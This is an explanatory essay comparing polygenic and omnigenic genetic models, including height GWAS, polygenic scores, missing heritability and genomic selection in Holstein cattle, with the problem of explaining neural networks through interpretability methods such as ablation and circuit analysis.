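# Polygenic and omnigenic models of complex traits as an analogy for explaining neural networks

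## Genes, traits and network parts: the terms and the question

In genetics, a polygenic model explains a trait such as height, or the risk of a disease such as schizophrenia, as the sum of many small genetic effects. The omnigenic model, a hypothesis from 2017, holds that nearly every gene active in the relevant cells affects the trait, mostly indirectly. Geneticists can now predict many such traits to a useful degree, and breeders can change them, though nobody can explain how most of the genetic differences involved affect the traits.

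Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, present a comparable puzzle. Their makers can read every number inside a network but cannot explain how it arrives at a given answer. The field of interpretability tries to explain this, and some of its results suggest that networks often work by adding up many small, overlapping contributions. This makes it worth examining how genetics has dealt with a similar problem.

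### Genes, variants and heritability

A genome is the full DNA sequence of an organism, in humans about three billion pairs of chemical letters. A gene is a stretch of that sequence from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. Because each group of three letters directly specifies one building block of the protein, Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, accept the old image of a blueprint for single proteins, but they reject it for whole organisms. How an organism develops depends heavily on gene regulation, in which proteins and RNA molecules bind to particular DNA sequences and so set which genes a cell uses, how strongly and when. A liver cell and a brain cell in the same person carry the same genes but regulate them differently.

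A variant is a position in the genome where people differ, most often by a single DNA letter, and the alternative versions are its alleles. People inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, so a person usually carries zero, one or two copies of a given allele. The variant's effect size is the average change in a trait associated with each copy of the allele. Some variants alter a protein, but most of those that geneticists have linked to traits lie outside the protein-coding sequence, according to the review *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*, which suggests that they act through gene regulation.

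Phenylketonuria (PKU) is a single-gene disorder. A child who inherits two faulty copies of the gene for one liver enzyme cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in most protein-rich food, and the surplus damages the growing brain. The chain from DNA to symptom is short, and it suggests treating the disorder with a diet low in phenylalanine, starting soon after birth.

Height has no such chain. In most people, it depends on a great many genetic variants of modest effect, together with nutrition, illness and other circumstances. The Tech Interactive's *How can someone be a very different height from their parents?* compares these variants to light switches, some of which add a millimetre while others subtract two. A few rare variants have large effects. According to the US National Library of Medicine's MedlinePlus site, for example, variants in the gene *FGFR3* cause achondroplasia,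 a condition marked by short stature. Traits like height, which many variants and the environment influence together, are called complex traits.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that is statistically due to genetic differences:

*h*² = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance in the trait

The classical estimates of heritability come from twin studies. Identical twins share almost all their DNA and fraternal twins share half on average, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait, the trait probably has a genetic component. The simplest formula doubles the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations, assuming that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings. If identical twins correlated at 0.90 for some trait and fraternal twins at 0.50, the estimate would be 0.80.

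MedlinePlus explains that a heritability of 0.7 means genetic differences account for 70 percent of the variability in a trait among people, not that genes cause 70 percent of any one person's trait. The same site's page on height opens with this misreading, attributing about 80 percent of "an individual's height" to genetics. Heritability also depends on the environment. If everyone in a population began to eat the same food, the environmental part of the variance would shrink and heritability would rise without any change in a gene. Heritability doesn't show which genes affect a trait or how hard the trait is to change. PKU, for example, is highly heritable, but a diet prevents most of its harm.

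### The parts of a neural network

A neural network takes a list of numbers representing a text or an image and computes another list as its output. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers. Networks that classify images often use convolutional filters, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

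Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons, which works on each position separately. *NEAT* (2025), a paper on tracing concepts to neurons, expresses the attention output as a sum over heads and the block's output as a sum over neurons, each weighted by its activation. Later layers apply further non-linear functions to what earlier layers have added, so the network as a whole is not a single sum.

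A language model's weights start out random, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The model then tries to predict the next word trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. After training, researchers can read every weight and record every activation. These data are more complete than what neuroscientists can get from a brain, but they do not explain the model's behavior and are of little help in predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

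Interpretability researchers choose a unit of analysis, such as a component, a feature or a circuit. A component is a part of the network, such as a neuron, a filter or an attention head. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something, such as the fact that the text is in French, and it may be spread over many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that is said to carry out a particular behaviour.

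Researchers usually test a component's importance by ablation, which means switching it off, or replacing its activation with an average taken over many inputs, and seeing how the output changes. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have found clusters of components that do the same job, and have seen other components take over the function of one they had switched off. A small effect may therefore mean either that a component does little or that others can do its job.

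### A clean algorithm and a bag of heuristics

A clean algorithm for deciding which of two words comes first in a dictionary compares their first letters. If those match, it compares the next letters, and continues until it finds a difference or one word ends. The procedure is short and works for every pair of words.

A bag of heuristics might do the same job with rules of thumb that award points to the left-hand word:

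- add 2 if the left word begins with a, b or c;
- add 2 if the right word begins with s or a later letter;
- subtract 2 if the left word begins with s or a later letter.

A positive total puts the left word first. For "candle" and "thunder" the total is 4, which gives the right order. For "stone" and "stove" the rules cancel out, so the answer is only a guess. More rules would resolve some of these cases, and with enough of them the bag would appear to order ordinary words well.

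The algorithm and the bag of rules respond differently to losing a part. Removing the step that moves on to the next letter makes the algorithm fail on every pair that shares a first letter, and only on those pairs. Without the rule about a, b and c, the bag still puts "candle" before "thunder", by 2 points instead of 4, and fails only on pairs that no other rule covers, such as "banana" and "lemon". Height is more like the bag, because it has many contributions with a good deal of redundancy and depends little on any single one.

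In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) call the way several language models do arithmetic a "bag of heuristics". They distinguish it from both memorisation and a general algorithm. A model that memorised would store the answer to each problem separately, while a heuristic covers a whole pattern of inputs.

The LessWrong post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* promotes this notion but concedes a weakness in it. The post defines a heuristic as a simple, local, interpretable function that the network has learned from its training data, and admits that almost anything breaks down into such functions if the bag is infinitely large. One could rewrite even the dictionary algorithm as an enormous list of special cases. Calling a network a bag of heuristics is therefore informative only if someone has identified the heuristics and shown that a manageable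 number of them accounts for the network's behaviour.

### Prediction, control and understanding

People may want an explanation to help them predict, control or understand an outcome. Prediction means saying in advance what the outcome will be, such as how tall a child will grow or how a model will answer a prompt nobody has tried. Control means changing the outcome on purpose. Understanding, as meant here, requires a mechanistic explanation, an account of which parts do what and how their organisation produces the outcome.

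In PKU the three come together, but in other diseases understanding can come before control. Huntington disease, a fatal brain disorder, is caused by variants in a single gene, *HTT*. According to the geneticist Naomi Wray, such discoveries have improved understanding of the mechanisms of several diseases but have led to only limited progress towards new treatments.

A polygenic score adds up a person's genetic variants, each weighted by its estimated effect on a trait. Plomin and von Stumm (2021), in *Polygenic scores*, point out that a score can be predictive without any knowledge of the processes that link genes to behaviour. Their long-term goal is still to explain how genes affect behaviour through the brain, but they consider prediction an achievement in its own right because it is immediately useful.

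Researchers can also control neural networks without understanding them. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers sometimes have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, yet manage to alter the model's information about that concept by editing somewhere else. So a successful edit is weak evidence that researchers have found the mechanism.

Evolutionary theorists have terms for this split. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review of how genomes map to bodies, separates generative properties (how a genome is used to produce an organism) from variational properties (how changes in the genome map to changes in the organism). A polygenic score is variational knowledge, and so is the signal that trains a neural network, which records how a change in the weights changes the error. Variational properties ultimately derive from generative ones, but the review suggests that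 it may be possible to understand the variational properties of complex organisms without knowing the generative ones.

Geneticists have become much better at predicting and controlling complex traits, with little understanding of how the parts produce the outcome. Must interpretability researchers settle for the same with neural networks? Researchers have started from opposite expectations. In *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that launched the study of circuits, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues held that "meaningful algorithms" could be found in the weights. The reviewer in a LessWrong *Book Review* had once argued that neither organisms nor deep networks should contain structure that humans can follow, since nobody designed them to be understood. Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, which describes such structure in living cells, was a major reason the reviewer changed their mind.

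### Earlier comparisons and a table of correspondences

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander applies the genetic idea most broadly, in *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He recalls that people spent years looking for "the gene for" intelligence or depression, as if every trait had a single-gene cause like cystic fibrosis, and that almost none of the findings were real. The field recovered once researchers accepted that thousands of causes were involved and began measuring them all.

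Alexander wonders whether other stuck sciences could do the same. For depression, he imagines a "polycausal score" that would involve measuring a hundred variables in millions of people, such as blood zinc and a mother's love, and checking how much of the variation they jointly predict. He expects this would be expensive and fail. Genes are discrete and causation runs one way, from genes to traits, whereas psychological causes affect one another. The essay never mentions neural networks, but this reservation is relevant to them because components in later layers depend on those in earlier ones.

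Two of his asides clarify the difference between prediction and understanding. A Martian anthropologist might group big houses, sports cars and designer clothes under the label "wealth" and predict it accurately from people's occupation and schooling, without understanding that wealth is having a lot of money. Prozac can help someone whose depression began with a grandfather's death, so a treatment may work without addressing the cause.

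Others have compared genetics and neural networks directly. *From genotypes to organisms* compares the omnigenic model to deep learning because both fields study how complex behaviour emerges from thousands or millions of simple parts. Mitchell and Cheney use neural networks to describe the genome, likening it to the compressed inner code of a network that generates images. Chris Olah, in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), compares neurons to genes because both can have several unrelated effects. He calls his analogies speculative and advises "a big grain of salt". Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, borrow geneticists' "guilt-by-association" reasoning, which groups genes whose activity rises and falls together, and apply it to attention heads.

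The correspondences below are conjectures that none of these authors proposed in this form. The cases from height to Claude will test each row.

| Genetics | Neural network | What the match requires |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Component | That a component is a natural unit, as a DNA letter is |
| Person | Prompt, or an ablated copy of the network | That varying the input or damaging the network can stand in for inherited differences |
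| Trait | Output, such as the probability of a particular next token | That one output is as well defined as a height in centimetres |
| Polygenic score | Additive attribution: the summed effects of separate components | That effects add up, with little interaction between parts |

The row for persons needs explaining because association studies rely on differences between people's genomes, whereas copies of a trained network are identical. A researcher therefore has to create the variation, either by giving the same network many prompts or by ablating different components in different copies. Prompts change the network's activations but not its weights, so they resemble environments more than genomes. Ablated copies are more like persons, but ablation damages the network, while most human variants are ordinary alternatives that many healthy people carry.

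## Height: how association studies and polygenic scores work

Height is easy to measure and highly heritable, and geneticists have linked more common variants to it than to any other human trait. They have also used height to develop or test many of their methods for studying complex traits.

### How separate genes produce a bell curve

In the early 1900s, scientists disagreed about whether the pattern of inheritance that Gregor Mendel had found in peas could explain a trait like height. The Mendelians studied traits that come in distinct kinds, such as purple or white flowers. The biometricians measured traits that vary continuously, and believed that Mendelian genetics could not account for this variation, according to *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017).

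The statistician Ronald Fisher settled the dispute in 1918. Suppose a single variant affects height, its two alleles are equally common, and each copy of one allele adds the same amount. People then fall into three groups, with zero, one or two copies, in the proportions 1:2:1. Two such variants give five totals, in the proportions 1:4:6:4:1. Ten give 21, with most people near the middle, and differences in nutrition and health blur the steps between totals. As the number of independent variants grows, the distribution approaches a bell curve, even though each gene comes in discrete versions.

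The same reasoning gives the size of each contribution. If an allele has frequency *p*, the number of copies a person carries has a variance of 2*p*(1−*p*). An allele that adds β millimetres per copy therefore contributes this much to the variance in height:

variance from one variant = 2*p*(1−*p*)β²

The contributions of independent variants to the variance add up. Among adults of one sex, height has a standard deviation of about 65 mm, so its variance is about 4,225 mm². If 100 equally strong variants with *p* = 0.5 produced 80 percent of that variance, each would have to add 8.2 mm per copy. With 10,000 variants, each would have to add only 0.82 mm. Fisher's infinitesimal model is the limit as the number of variants grows without bound and their individual effects shrink towards zero.

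Fisher also worked out how strongly relatives should resemble each other if many genes and the environment shape a trait together. *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS*, an introduction to his method, explains that geneticists could use it to estimate genetic variance from family resemblance without knowing how many variants were involved or how large their effects were. Plant and animal breeders used the model successfully for decades without knowing how many genes affected any particular trait. Human geneticists mostly expected a handful of genes with moderately strong effects. Boyle and colleagues recall that when a 1999 analysis of autism concluded that at least 15 genes must be involved, the number seemed strikingly high.

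### From DNA samples to associated regions

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests hundreds of thousands to millions of variants, one at a time, for association with a trait. To study height, researchers collect each participant's DNA and measure their height. A chip reads each person's alleles at several hundred thousand positions, usually SNPs (single-letter variants) that are common in the population. Software infers the alleles at many of the positions in between by comparing each person with a reference set of more fully sequenced genomes.

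For each variant, the researchers fit a straight line:

height = constant + β × (copies of the allele: 0, 1 or 2) + corrections for age, sex and ancestry + residual

The slope β is the estimated effect size. A typical value for the stronger height variants is 1.43 mm, which is tiny compared with ordinary height differences between people. In a sample of 10,000 people, the standard error of the slope for an allele with *p* = 0.5 is about 0.9 mm, so an effect of 1.43 mm could easily be chance. In a sample of 250,000, the standard error falls to about 0.18 mm, so the same effect is very unlikely to be chance.

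Researchers usually declare an association when its *p*-value is below 5×10⁻⁸. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if the variant were not associated with the trait. Many sciences accept 0.05, but *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,385,132 SNPs. If none were associated with height, a cutoff of 0.05 would still produce about 69,000 false hits. At 5×10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million, the expected number of false hits is 0.07. In October 2018, only 55 percent of the published associations in the GWAS Catalog, a public database, met this threshold, according to *A scientometric review of genome-wide association studies*.

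The strict threshold guards against chance associations but not against confounding by ancestry. Suppose a sample combines two populations, and people in one are taller because they eat better. Any allele more common in the taller population will be associated with height, even if it has no effect on height. Researchers therefore compute principal components, the main axes along which the genomes in the sample differ, and add them to the regression, which in effect compares people with others of similar ancestry. Yengo and colleagues also analysed five ancestry groups separately before combining them, and found that the remaining bias had little effect on their results. Family background and local environment can still distort a GWAS, but this is a bigger problem for studies of schooling than of height.

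Another complication is linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between nearby variants. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so people who carry a particular allele usually carry the same neighbouring alleles. A variant with no effect on height will therefore be associated with height if it is correlated with a causal one. If the correlation between the two is *r*, the non-causal variant appears to explain *r*² times as much variance as the causal one.

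Yengo and colleagues found that about 18 percent of all tested SNPs, or roughly 250,000, passed the threshold when tested one at a time. After they accounted for other SNPs nearby, 12,111 remained associated with height. Even these are mostly markers rather than causes. SNPs are on the chip because they are common and easy to read, and according to *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature*, the associated SNP itself has turned out to be the cause only in rare cases. Yengo and colleagues used an earlier prediction that the causal variant lies within 35,000 DNA letters of the marker more than 80 percent of the time. A hit therefore identifies a region, which may contain hundreds of other variants.

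### Building and testing a polygenic score

In symbols, a polygenic score is:

*S* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₘ*x*ₘ = Σβ*x*

Here *x* is the number of copies, and *m* is the number of variants in the score. Someone with two copies of an allele worth 1.4 mm and one copy of an allele worth −0.8 mm would have a score of 2.0 mm from those two variants. Actual height scores have several thousand to several million terms.

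The slopes from a GWAS make poor weights. Because of linkage disequilibrium, adding the slopes of ten correlated markers near one causal variant would count its effect ten times. Slopes that pass a strict threshold also tend to be too large, a bias called the winner's curse, because a variant is more likely to pass if chance has exaggerated its effect.

Most methods deal with both problems by estimating the effects jointly and shrinking them towards zero. Depope, Bajzik and colleagues (2026), in *Joint modeling of whole-genome sequencing data for human height*, assume that many variants have no effect and that the effects of the others follow a mixture of bell curves of different widths. Their algorithm estimates the proportions from the data. A variant with weak evidence gets a weight near zero, while one with strong evidence keeps most of its estimated effect.

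A model with millions of weights can fit chance patterns in its sample, so researchers test the score on people whose data weren't used to build it. The usual measure of accuracy is *R*², the squared correlation between the score and actual height, after adjustment for age, sex and ancestry. Depope and colleagues trained their model on 414,055 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database, and tested it on 15,000 others. Its *R*² was 45.7 percent, compared with 23.1 percent on the same participants for LDpred2, a widely used method that works from summary results instead of individual records. The choice of weights alone can therefore greatly affect a score's accuracy.

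Yengo and colleagues tested their scores on 56,477 held-out UK Biobank participants. A score based on the 12,111 variants explained about 40 percent of the variance in height in people of European ancestry, and one based on about 1.1 million SNPs explained 44.7 percent. An *R*² of 40 percent means a correlation of 0.63 between predicted and actual height. If the standard deviation of height is 65 mm, the typical prediction error is about 50 mm, so the score narrows the range but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person.

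Averaging the heights of a person's two parents, a much older method, predicts height about as well as a polygenic score. The average predicted 43.8 percent of the variance without any DNA, and adding a polygenic score raised the figure to about 55 percent because the two contain partly different information. Full siblings share the same parental average, so it cannot predict which of them will be taller, but the score accounted for about 33 percent of the variance in height between siblings.

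### From 54 regions to 12,111 variants

The first large GWAS of height explained discouragingly little of the variation. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that three studies, with a combined sample of more than 50,000 people, found 54 loci, or places in the genome, that explained about 5 percent. *Identification, Replication, and Fine-Mapping of Loci Associated with Adult Height* reports that a later study of more than 180,000 people found 180 loci, which explained about 10 percent. Wood and colleagues, whose 2014 results Boyle and colleagues used, found 697 loci, which explained 16 percent.

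| Year | People in the study | Associations found | Variance in height explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | more than 50,000 | 54 loci | about 5% |
| 2010 | more than 180,000 | 180 loci | about 10% |
| 2014 | about 250,000 | 697 loci | 16% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 variants | about 40% (European ancestries) |

Progress took such large samples because each variant explains so little of the variance, as Fisher's arithmetic shows. Boyle and colleagues give 1.43 mm as the median effect of the variants that had passed the threshold. With *p* = 0.5, such a variant contributes 0.5 × 1.43² = 1.02 mm², or about 0.024 percent of the total variance of 4,225 mm². Together, 697 such variants would explain about 17 percent, close to the 16 percent in the 2014 study. The match is partly luck, because rarer alleles contribute less and stronger ones contribute more.

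Boyle and colleagues found that the median SNP across the whole genome, including SNPs that didn't pass the threshold, has an effect of 0.14 mm. At the same allele frequency, it explains 0.00023 percent of the variance, about a hundredth as much as the 1.43 mm variant. A GWAS needs roughly 120,000 people for a 50 percent chance of detecting the 1.43 mm variant, and nearly 13 million for the 0.14 mm one.

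To find out whether such weak signals were real, Boyle and colleagues ranked all SNPs by their *p*-values in the 2014 data and checked whether the alleles that seemed to increase height also did so in a smaller, separate study. The direction of effect tended to agree even for SNPs with *p*-values as high as 0.5, which researchers running an ordinary GWAS would dismiss as noise. Boyle and colleagues estimated from this and other evidence that 62 percent of common SNPs are associated with height, most of them only through linkage disequilibrium with a nearby causal variant. They also estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height themselves. The estimate of 100,000 depends on simplifying assumptions, although an earlier calculation by a different method gave 93,000.

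Yengo and colleagues combined 281 studies, including data from the genetic testing company 23andMe. The 12,111 variants they identified fall into 7,209 regions that cover about 21 percent of the genome. They estimated the heritability due to SNPs inside and outside these regions. In people of European ancestry, the regions accounted for essentially all of the heritability that common SNPs can explain, and in the other groups they accounted for more than 90 percent of it. Regions around a random set of similar SNPs accounted for only about 27 percent.

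This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Boyle and colleagues that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters contain variants affecting height. The later study had about twenty times as many people and directly measured the contribution of the rest of the genome, so its narrower map deserves more weight. But variants outside the 7,209 regions could still have effects too weak to add noticeably to the variance.

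Larger samples also bring diminishing returns. When Yengo and colleagues enlarged their European-ancestry sample from 2.5 to 4.1 million people, the number of associated variants rose from 7,020 to 9,863, but the score's accuracy rose by less than 2.7 percentage points. Other traits may be far from this stage. The researchers roughly extrapolated that an equally complete map for body mass index would require 50 million people.

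### Weaker prediction outside European ancestries

About 76 percent of the people in the 2022 study had mainly European ancestry. The score based on the 12,111 variants predicted about 40 percent of the variance in height among people of that ancestry, but only 10 to 20 percent in other groups. The lowest figure, around 10 percent, was for people of mainly African ancestry.

The evidence from Yengo and colleagues is mostly against the explanation that different genes affect height in different populations. More than 91 percent of the associations they found in the other groups lay within 100,000 DNA letters of one found in Europeans, and the estimated effects were similar, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.99 between groups.

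Differences in linkage disequilibrium better explain the loss of accuracy between populations. A marker may reliably indicate a causal variant in one population but do so poorly in another, where the two alleles occur together less often. Allele frequencies also differ, so a variant that contributes a lot of variance in one group may contribute little in another. Yengo and colleagues calculated that these two differences can account for up to about 84 percent of the accuracy lost between European and African ancestries.

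A SNP's association with height can differ between ancestry groups. For one SNP near the gene *PAWR*, the G allele has a frequency of 84 percent in the European-ancestry sample and 23 percent in the African-ancestry sample. Each copy is associated with an increase of 0.034 standard deviations (about 2 mm) in the African-ancestry group and with practically no difference in the European-ancestry group. Either the effect itself differs or the SNP is a marker for a nearby causal variant in only one of the groups, and the GWAS can't show which.

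More data from Europeans does little to fix this. A score built from 453 SNPs found in people of African ancestry predicted 8.5 percent of the variance in height in that group. The score built from 9,863 SNPs found in a European-ancestry sample about 14 times as large predicted 6 to 7 percent.

### The search for the missing heritability

Twin and family studies had put the heritability of height at about 80 percent, but the variants found in the first GWAS explained only about 5 percent of the variance. Geneticists called the difference missing heritability. *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* lists the explanations they proposed: many undiscovered common variants with small effects, rare variants that the genotyping chips did not cover, larger structural changes in the DNA, interactions among genes or between genes and the environment, effects that depend on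 which parent passed on an allele, and inflated estimates of heritability.

Most of the missing heritability was spread over common variants whose effects were too small to pass the threshold. Researchers can estimate the total contribution of common variants without identifying any of them, by comparing thousands of people who are not close relatives. If pairs of people who are slightly more similar across all their SNPs are also slightly more alike in height, the SNPs as a whole must be associated with height. By this method, common SNPs account for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in height. The 2022 study found enough individual variants to account for nearly all of that contribution.

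That still left a gap between 50 and 80 percent, and rare variants were the obvious candidates to explain it. In *Solving the missing heritability problem* (2019), Young warned that sequencing more genomes would not remove the methodological problems, such as the assumption in twin studies that identical and fraternal twins grow up in equally similar surroundings.

In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since used the complete genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry to estimate how much 40 million variants, including alleles as rare as one in 10,000, contribute to heritability. Across 34 traits, these variants accounted for an average of 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same database. For height, the estimate was 70.9 percent from whole genomes and 88.2 percent from relatives,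 so about a fifth of the heritability is still unexplained. Both figures have standard errors of 1 percentage point or less, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

Heritability estimates for height also need correcting for assortative mating, the tendency of tall people to have children with other tall people, which distorts some methods more than others. A second method initially gave a whole-genome heritability of 86.2 percent. When Wainschtein and colleagues corrected this estimate for assortative mating, it fell to 70.2 percent, close to their main estimate.

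Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* observes that partisans on both sides thought the study had settled the debate but disagreed about the answer. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, attributes the missing heritability to inflated estimates from twin studies. It compares the twin studies' average estimate of 50 to 60 percent with averages of about 30 percent from three newer methods, two of which use genetic differences within families to exclude much of the shared environment. The post makes a strong case that twin studies overestimate heritability on average, but each of its averages covers a different set of traits.

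The whole-genome estimate for height is high and, according to the same post, barely changes when researchers correct for ancestry and birthplace. The unexplained fifth may come from still rarer variants or from structural changes that current sequencing misses, or the estimate from relatives may be too high. Wainschtein and colleagues don't determine how much each of these contributes.

Studies published in 2026 have begun to identify the rare variants. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 associations between rarer variants and height, body mass index or waist-hip ratio, and finds that 97 percent of the rare-variant associations lie near regions already known from GWAS. In November, *Rare-variant genetic architecture of height in over 1.4 million individuals* (Kosmicki, Ganel and colleagues, 2026)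 linked rare protein-altering variants in 207 genes to height. Venzhega (2026) reports in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* that the rarest variants, in 17 of these genes, were associated with an average height difference of almost 9 cm, compared with less than 2 mm for a typical common variant. *Rare Genetic Variants Linked to Human Height Differences of Almost 7 Inches* (Nield, 2026) puts the largest differences at about 17 cm.

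Such variants have a large effect on the people who carry them but contribute little to the variance in a population. An allele that changes height by 90 mm and has a frequency of one in 10,000 explains about 0.04 percent of the variance, less than twice as much as the common allele that changes height by 1.43 mm. However, the summed effects of common variants may not explain why a particular person is unusually tall or short. Neuroscience News describes a study of 74 traits, such as cholesterol and body weight, in which rare variants played a much larger part at the extremes.

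### What the list of variants tells a biologist

Yengo and colleagues compared the positions of the variants with those of 462 genes in which mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. They found that such a gene was about 2.5 times as likely to be near a cluster of associated variants as near an isolated one. The densest cluster, with 25 separate signals, is next to *ACAN*, a gene doctors already knew from syndromes of short stature. These results confirm that ordinary differences in height involve some of the same genes as rare growth disorders.

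It is much less informative about individual variants. To explain one, a biologist would have to find out which DNA change in the region is causal, which gene it affects, in what type of cell and at what age, and how that alters bone growth. Distance is an uncertain guide to which gene a variant affects, since up to 31 percent of the 12,111 variants lie more than 50,000 DNA letters from any gene. Yengo and colleagues call identifying the genes and mechanisms a key bottleneck.

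Complete genomes have not removed this bottleneck. When Depope and colleagues analysed nearly 17 million variants together, they could attribute an effect to a specific variant, or to a small set of closely correlated ones, in only 501 cases at 95 percent confidence. They had found 2,070 such cases when they analysed about 2 million SNPs in the same people. With more candidates, the evidence for any one variant is often weaker. Depope and colleagues expect a full account to require hundreds of millions of variants measured in millions of people.

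Larger samples also improved prediction more than they improved biological insight. Yengo and colleagues repeated their analysis with samples of between 130,000 and 5.3 million people. The same broad groups of genes stood out at every size, and about 250,000 people were enough to identify them. Adding millions more people mainly improved the accuracy of the score and the map of associated regions. The variants detected only in the larger samples had smaller effects and tended to lie further from the known growth genes, where their role is harder to interpret.

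## Dairy cattle: changing a trait without knowing its mechanism

Dairy breeders have the same problem as researchers who study height. They can find regions of the genome associated with milk yield, but they seldom know which variants in those regions affect it, or how. But breeders care more about improving their cows than about explaining the trait. Since 2009, US breeders have chosen parents largely by adding up the small estimated effects of tens of thousands of genetic markers.

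A bull gives no milk, so breeders can't directly measure his genetic merit for milk production. They instead estimate his breeding value, the sum of the average effects of all his alleles. Each calf inherits half of this value on average. Breeders traditionally estimated it with a progeny test, in which they let a young bull father a group of daughters, waited until the daughters were giving milk, and averaged their records. The estimates were accurate but took years.

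### Scoring an animal by all its markers

In the 1990s, geneticists hoped to shorten the wait by finding the genes responsible for milk yield and testing calves for them. According to *Genomic selection in livestock populations*, geneticists occasionally found a causal mutation, but only where it explained an unusually large share of the genetic variance. Most traits depend on many genes. The gain from selecting on markers is nearly proportional to the share of genetic variance the markers explain, so tests for a few genes could produce only a small gain.

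Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, proposed using all the markers at once. They simulated a population and tried to estimate the effects of about 50,000 haplotypes (combinations of neighbouring alleles) from a limited number of animals with records. Ordinary regression cannot estimate so many effects together. They compared three alternatives by their accuracy, meaning the correlation between predicted and true genetic values in the next generation:

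- Keeping only the largest effects gave an accuracy of 0.32, because the method overestimated those effects and ignored the rest.
- Keeping every effect, and shrinking them all as if each stretch of chromosome contributed equally to the variance, gave 0.73.
- Letting the contribution differ from one stretch to another gave 0.85.

Assuming equal contributions more than doubled the accuracy in the simulation, even though the contributions were far from equal. Predicting an animal's total genetic value did not require knowing where the effects were.

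Breeders use genomic selection to change a trait without knowing its mechanism. They first assemble a reference population of animals with both DNA data and performance records, using daughters' records for bulls. They use these data to estimate the effects of all the genetic markers together. They then score newborn calves from their DNA and breed from the highest-scoring calves as soon as they are old enough.

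*DGAT1* has the strongest confirmed effect of any gene on milk production, but it has contributed surprisingly little to recent progress. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) found in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that its allele frequencies had changed little since the mid-1980s. This is probably because the allele that raises fat yield lowers milk and protein yields, and breeders want all three.

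### Why a less accurate score can win

The breeder's equation gives the expected genetic gain per year:

*R* = *i* · *r* · σ ÷ *L*

- *R* is the average improvement in breeding value per year.
- *i* is the selection intensity: how far the chosen parents exceed the average of all candidates on the selection criterion, in standard deviations. Choosing the best 5 percent gives an *i* of about 2.
- *r* is the accuracy, the correlation between estimated and true breeding values.
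- σ is the standard deviation of true breeding values in the population.
- *L* is the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born.

With *i* = 2 and typical round numbers for the other terms, the two methods compare as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Generation interval | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progeny test | 0.9 | 7 years | 2 × 0.9 × σ ÷ 7 = 0.26σ |
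| Genomic score | 0.75 | 2.5 years | 2 × 0.75 × σ ÷ 2.5 = 0.60σ |

The genomic score is less accurate than the progeny test for any one bull, but it more than doubles the yearly gain because it is available much sooner. At a generation interval of 2.5 years, an accuracy of 0.32 would be enough to match the progeny test's yearly gain. Meuwissen and colleagues got that accuracy from the largest effects alone, so on these numbers a test based only on the strongest markers would not have sped up progress.

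### Faster gains in US Holsteins

Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit*, measured this effect in US Holsteins. Net merit is an index, in dollars, of the profit a breeder can expect from an animal's genes, and it combines milk, fat and protein yields with lifespan, udder health, fertility and other traits. The researchers calculated the parents' age and genetic superiority over the average separately for fathers of bulls, mothers of bulls, fathers of cows and mothers of cows, because breeders select the parents of bulls much more strictly.

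| Parents | Age at birth of offspring, 2006–2010 | Age, 2011–2016 | Superiority in net merit, 2006–2010 | Superiority, 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 6.6 years | 3.1 years | $370 | $521 |
| Fathers of cows | 6.7 years | 5.3 years | $256 | $387 |
| Mothers of bulls | 4.0 years | 3.0 years | $192 | $350 |
| Mothers of cows | 3.7 years | 3.5 years | $27 | $32 |
| Sum | 21.0 years | 14.9 years | $845 | $1,290 |

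Dividing the summed superiority by the summed ages gives the annual gain, which rose from about $40 to about $87. Shorter generations alone would have raised it only to $57. The rest of the increase came from selecting better parents, probably because a cheap DNA test lets breeders compare many more candidates. The same calculation for Brown Swiss, a much smaller breed with far fewer genotyped animals, gives an increase from about $23 to $28.

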